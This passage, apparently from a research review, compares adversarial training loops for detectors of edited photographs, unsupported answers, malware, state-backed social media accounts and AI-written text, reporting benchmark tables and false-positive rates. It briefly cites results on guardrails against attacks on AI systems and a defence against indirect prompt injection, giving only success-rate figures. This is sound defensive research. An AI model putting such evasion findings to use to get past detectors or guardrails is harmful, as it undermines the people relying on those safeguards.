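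The accurate answers in the training data come from the base model and the unsupported ones come from the trained generator, so a detector could score well on this data by learning to tell the two models' styles apart, without checking the answers against the document. The gains on outside test sets suggest that this isn't the main thing it learned.

### Edited photographs, with and without the gate

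Bao and colleagues block that shortcut by pairing each edited photograph with its original, so that the edit is the only systematic difference between the two classes. Their detector, a vision-language model with nine billion parameters, initially scored 69.6% on a public deepfake benchmark. Training on edits from an untrained editor raised its score to 72.1%. Two further rounds, each against an editor newly trained to fool the detector, raised it to 76.0% and then 79.5%.

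They also ran several alternatives from the 72.1% detector, and tested each on a second benchmark of images containing anomalies such as impossible mechanics.

| Training after the first round | Deepfake benchmark | Anomaly benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 85.7 |
| More training on the same edits | 74.3 | 88.0 |
| New photographs, untrained editor | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| One round, trained editor, no reward gate | 66.7 | 81.1 |
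| One round, trained editor, unpaired real photographs | 73.2 | 85.2 |
| One full round | 76.0 | 87.6 |
| Two full rounds | 79.5 | 92.2 |

On the anomaly benchmark, a detector trained for longer on the same edits did better than one trained for one full round, but much worse than one trained for two. Its performance peaked early, and as training continued, the share of real photographs it recognised as real fell from above 60% to below 50%.

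The ungated round is the clearest measurement of how drifted samples affect a detector. The retrained detector labelled most images fake, so it caught 95.1% of the fakes but recognised only 38.2% of the real photographs. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the editor's drift, without the gate, toward barely edited pictures, which trained the detector to label realistic images as fake.

On a third benchmark, with fully synthetic images from ten families of generators, the last round of the full loop raised average accuracy from 90.2% to 92.8% but lowered accuracy on one family, Janus, from 86.5% to 73.1%. Bao and colleagues attribute this drop to the all-or-nothing reward given for fooling the detector, which does nothing to balance difficulty across families, so training can neglect a family that the harder edits no longer resemble. They suggest a graded reward but haven't tested one. Adding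 training data from the same benchmark brought accuracy on Janus back up to 84.3%.

### One round or several

The table compares how many points each round added.

| | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE, ResNet-50 | balanced accuracy | 14.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, eleven test sets | macro-F1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, RAGTruth | F1 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
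| Bao and colleagues, deepfakes | accuracy | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

In three of the four rows, the first round produced most of the gain. *FORK* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a guardrail that protects an AI system from attackers. The attack success rate, averaged over all versions of the attacker, fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% after its second. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, although these figures come from the tasks used in training.

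Bao and colleagues' gains didn't shrink, perhaps because their detector had more room to improve on the kind of fake that the editor makes. Accuracy on locally edited photographs rose from 44.8% for the untrained model to 82.5%, while accuracy on fully generated images rose only from 95.3% to 98.3%.

PROBE's developers think that later rounds mostly revisit similar variations, and another of their experiments supports this. Using three image generators in a single round gave 80.2%, while three rounds with one generator and the same total number of samples gave 80.1%. Using several generators may therefore widen the training data with less work than repeating the loop.

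All these systems keep one side fixed while the other trains. Duan and colleagues alternate at every training step, which is much closer to a generative adversarial network, but none of these studies compares the two schedules on the same models. UniGenDet, which trains image generation and detection together in one model, reached 99.2% on the benchmark of ten generator families but labelled nearly every image fake on the deepfake benchmark. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the change of test data, so it isn't evidence against joint training itself.

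### Gains against one opponent and gains elsewhere

A detector nearly always improves against the generator it trained on. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to alter malware, allowing only changes that a working program could contain. After several rounds of retraining, the agent's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. They warn that adversarial training can reduce robustness to other attacks, so the result covers only the changes the agent could make. Anderson and colleagues had much less success in 2018, when they added 1,543 evasive files to a training set of 100,000 others. Their agent's success rate on at most 200 held-out programs dropped from 12% to 8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

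A rapid fall in the attack success rate may only mean that the attacker is not producing new attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) trains an AI agent's defence against indirect prompt injection. Against a fixed set of attacks, the success rate fell from 40% to under 5% within three rounds. When the attacker kept learning, it took ten rounds to fall from 29% to 3%.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far such gains carry over. Its detector uses a Twitter account's posts to classify whether the account belongs to a state-backed influence campaign. Tian and Rizoiu alternated between training the detector and training three kinds of simulated accounts: copies of real campaign accounts, copies trained beforehand to attract reactions, and copies trained beforehand to evade a fixed detector. They sometimes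 trained each side against stored material from earlier stages to keep it effective against old opponents. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector trained on | Copies | Reaction-seeking | Pre-trained to evade | Real campaigns, unseen countries | Real campaigns like those in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past campaigns only | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Copies | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
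| Reaction-seeking | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Pre-trained to evade | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| All kinds, easiest first | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Training a detector against one kind of agent raised its score against that kind by 0.21 to 0.41. On real campaigns, it raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.05 for unseen countries and lowered it by about as much for familiar campaigns. The detector trained on all kinds gained 0.19 on unseen countries. Training order also mattered. With the same agents, the score on unseen countries was 0.74 in random order and 0.67 with the hardest first.

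Tian and Rizoiu also trained new evading agents against each finished detector. The best detector missed 18% to 23% of these, compared with 15% of the agents in their main test. This tests a repair more fairly than replaying old samples, because a real opponent would also adapt. For AI-written text, *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that RADAR, a detector trained to resist paraphrasing, did better than before on ordinary paraphrases but much worse on a stronger kind.

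### Whether unrealistic samples can help

Realistic samples are slow to make. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured about 45 seconds to make one altered malware file that still worked, compared with two milliseconds for an altered list of file features that might correspond to no real program. They compared the two kinds of sample as training data in three fields by measuring the trained models' accuracy against realistic attacks. For text, they tested the models with an attack that was not used in training.

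| Classifier | No hardening | Unrealistic samples | Realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic samples gave about a third to a little over half of the benefit for text, all of it for botnet traffic, and almost none for malware. Generating four times as many didn't help in the text or malware tests.

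Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to the direction in which each kind of sample moves away from the original. For text and botnet traffic, realistic and unrealistic changes had similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. For malware the similarity was 0.39, and the realistic changes were far larger. A tester with a few realistic samples could make this comparison before generating thousands. The malware gap is probably overstated, though, because the detector hardened on realistic samples was tested against the same attack that produced them.

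PROBE's results fit this account. Setting λ to zero removed the realism term, and the images' score on a model of human preferences fell from 4.37 to 0.01. The detector trained on these images still reached 74.7%, compared with 63.5% before the loop and 78.1% with the realism term. Unrealistic images therefore produced about three quarters of the gain achieved with the realism term. Raising λ to 2 increased the images' score to 4.88 but produced a slightly weaker detector, at 76.1%.

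Bao and colleagues' ungated photographs looked entirely natural because the editor had hardly changed them, yet they did more harm than PROBE's ruined images, which were unmistakably synthetic. For training a detector, a valid sample that looks wrong seems safer than a realistic one with a doubtful label.

### False alarms on real content

A detector can catch more fakes by flagging more images, real ones included. PROBE reports balanced accuracy, which can't rule this out. A figure of 78.1% could mean flagging 5% of real images and catching 61% of fakes, or flagging 40% and catching 96%. Average precision, which doesn't depend on one threshold, also rose from 73.5% to 84.7%, so the ResNet-50 detector became better at ranking fakes above real images, but its false positive rate remains unknown.

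Bao and colleagues' detector improved on both generated images and real photographs. The share of real photographs it wrongly flagged fell from 42.9% to 29.8% over the loop, though it was 34.3% for the untrained model. In the ungated round it was 61.8%. Tian and Rizoiu's detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary accounts before their loop and 10% after it, a difference within the variation between runs.

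Yang and colleagues tested their detector on RAGTruth. In question answering, the task their generator writes for, the share of unsupported answers the detector caught rose from 67.5% to 76.3% over three rounds, but the share of flagged answers that were unsupported fell from 72.0% to 66.7%. For every 100 unsupported answers, the detector therefore caught about nine more and raised about twelve more false alarms.

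Human text that a program has altered is a harder test. Shill and Nandi found that, with thresholds set at 1% false positives, RADAR flagged at most 3% of the altered human documents in one corpus, while Binoculars flagged up to 62%. Adversarial training may not explain RADAR's low rate, because a classifier built on RoBERTa also flagged at most 7%.

Retraining shifts a detector's scores, so a threshold chosen before the loop may no longer give the same false positive rate afterwards. In one comparison, Tian and Rizoiu therefore set the thresholds of the old and retrained detectors so that each flagged 10% of ordinary accounts. The loop then raised the share of campaign accounts caught by only three or four percentage points in two campaigns that the old detector already handled well. In a campaign by Russia's military intelligence service, the share rose from 42% to 73%.
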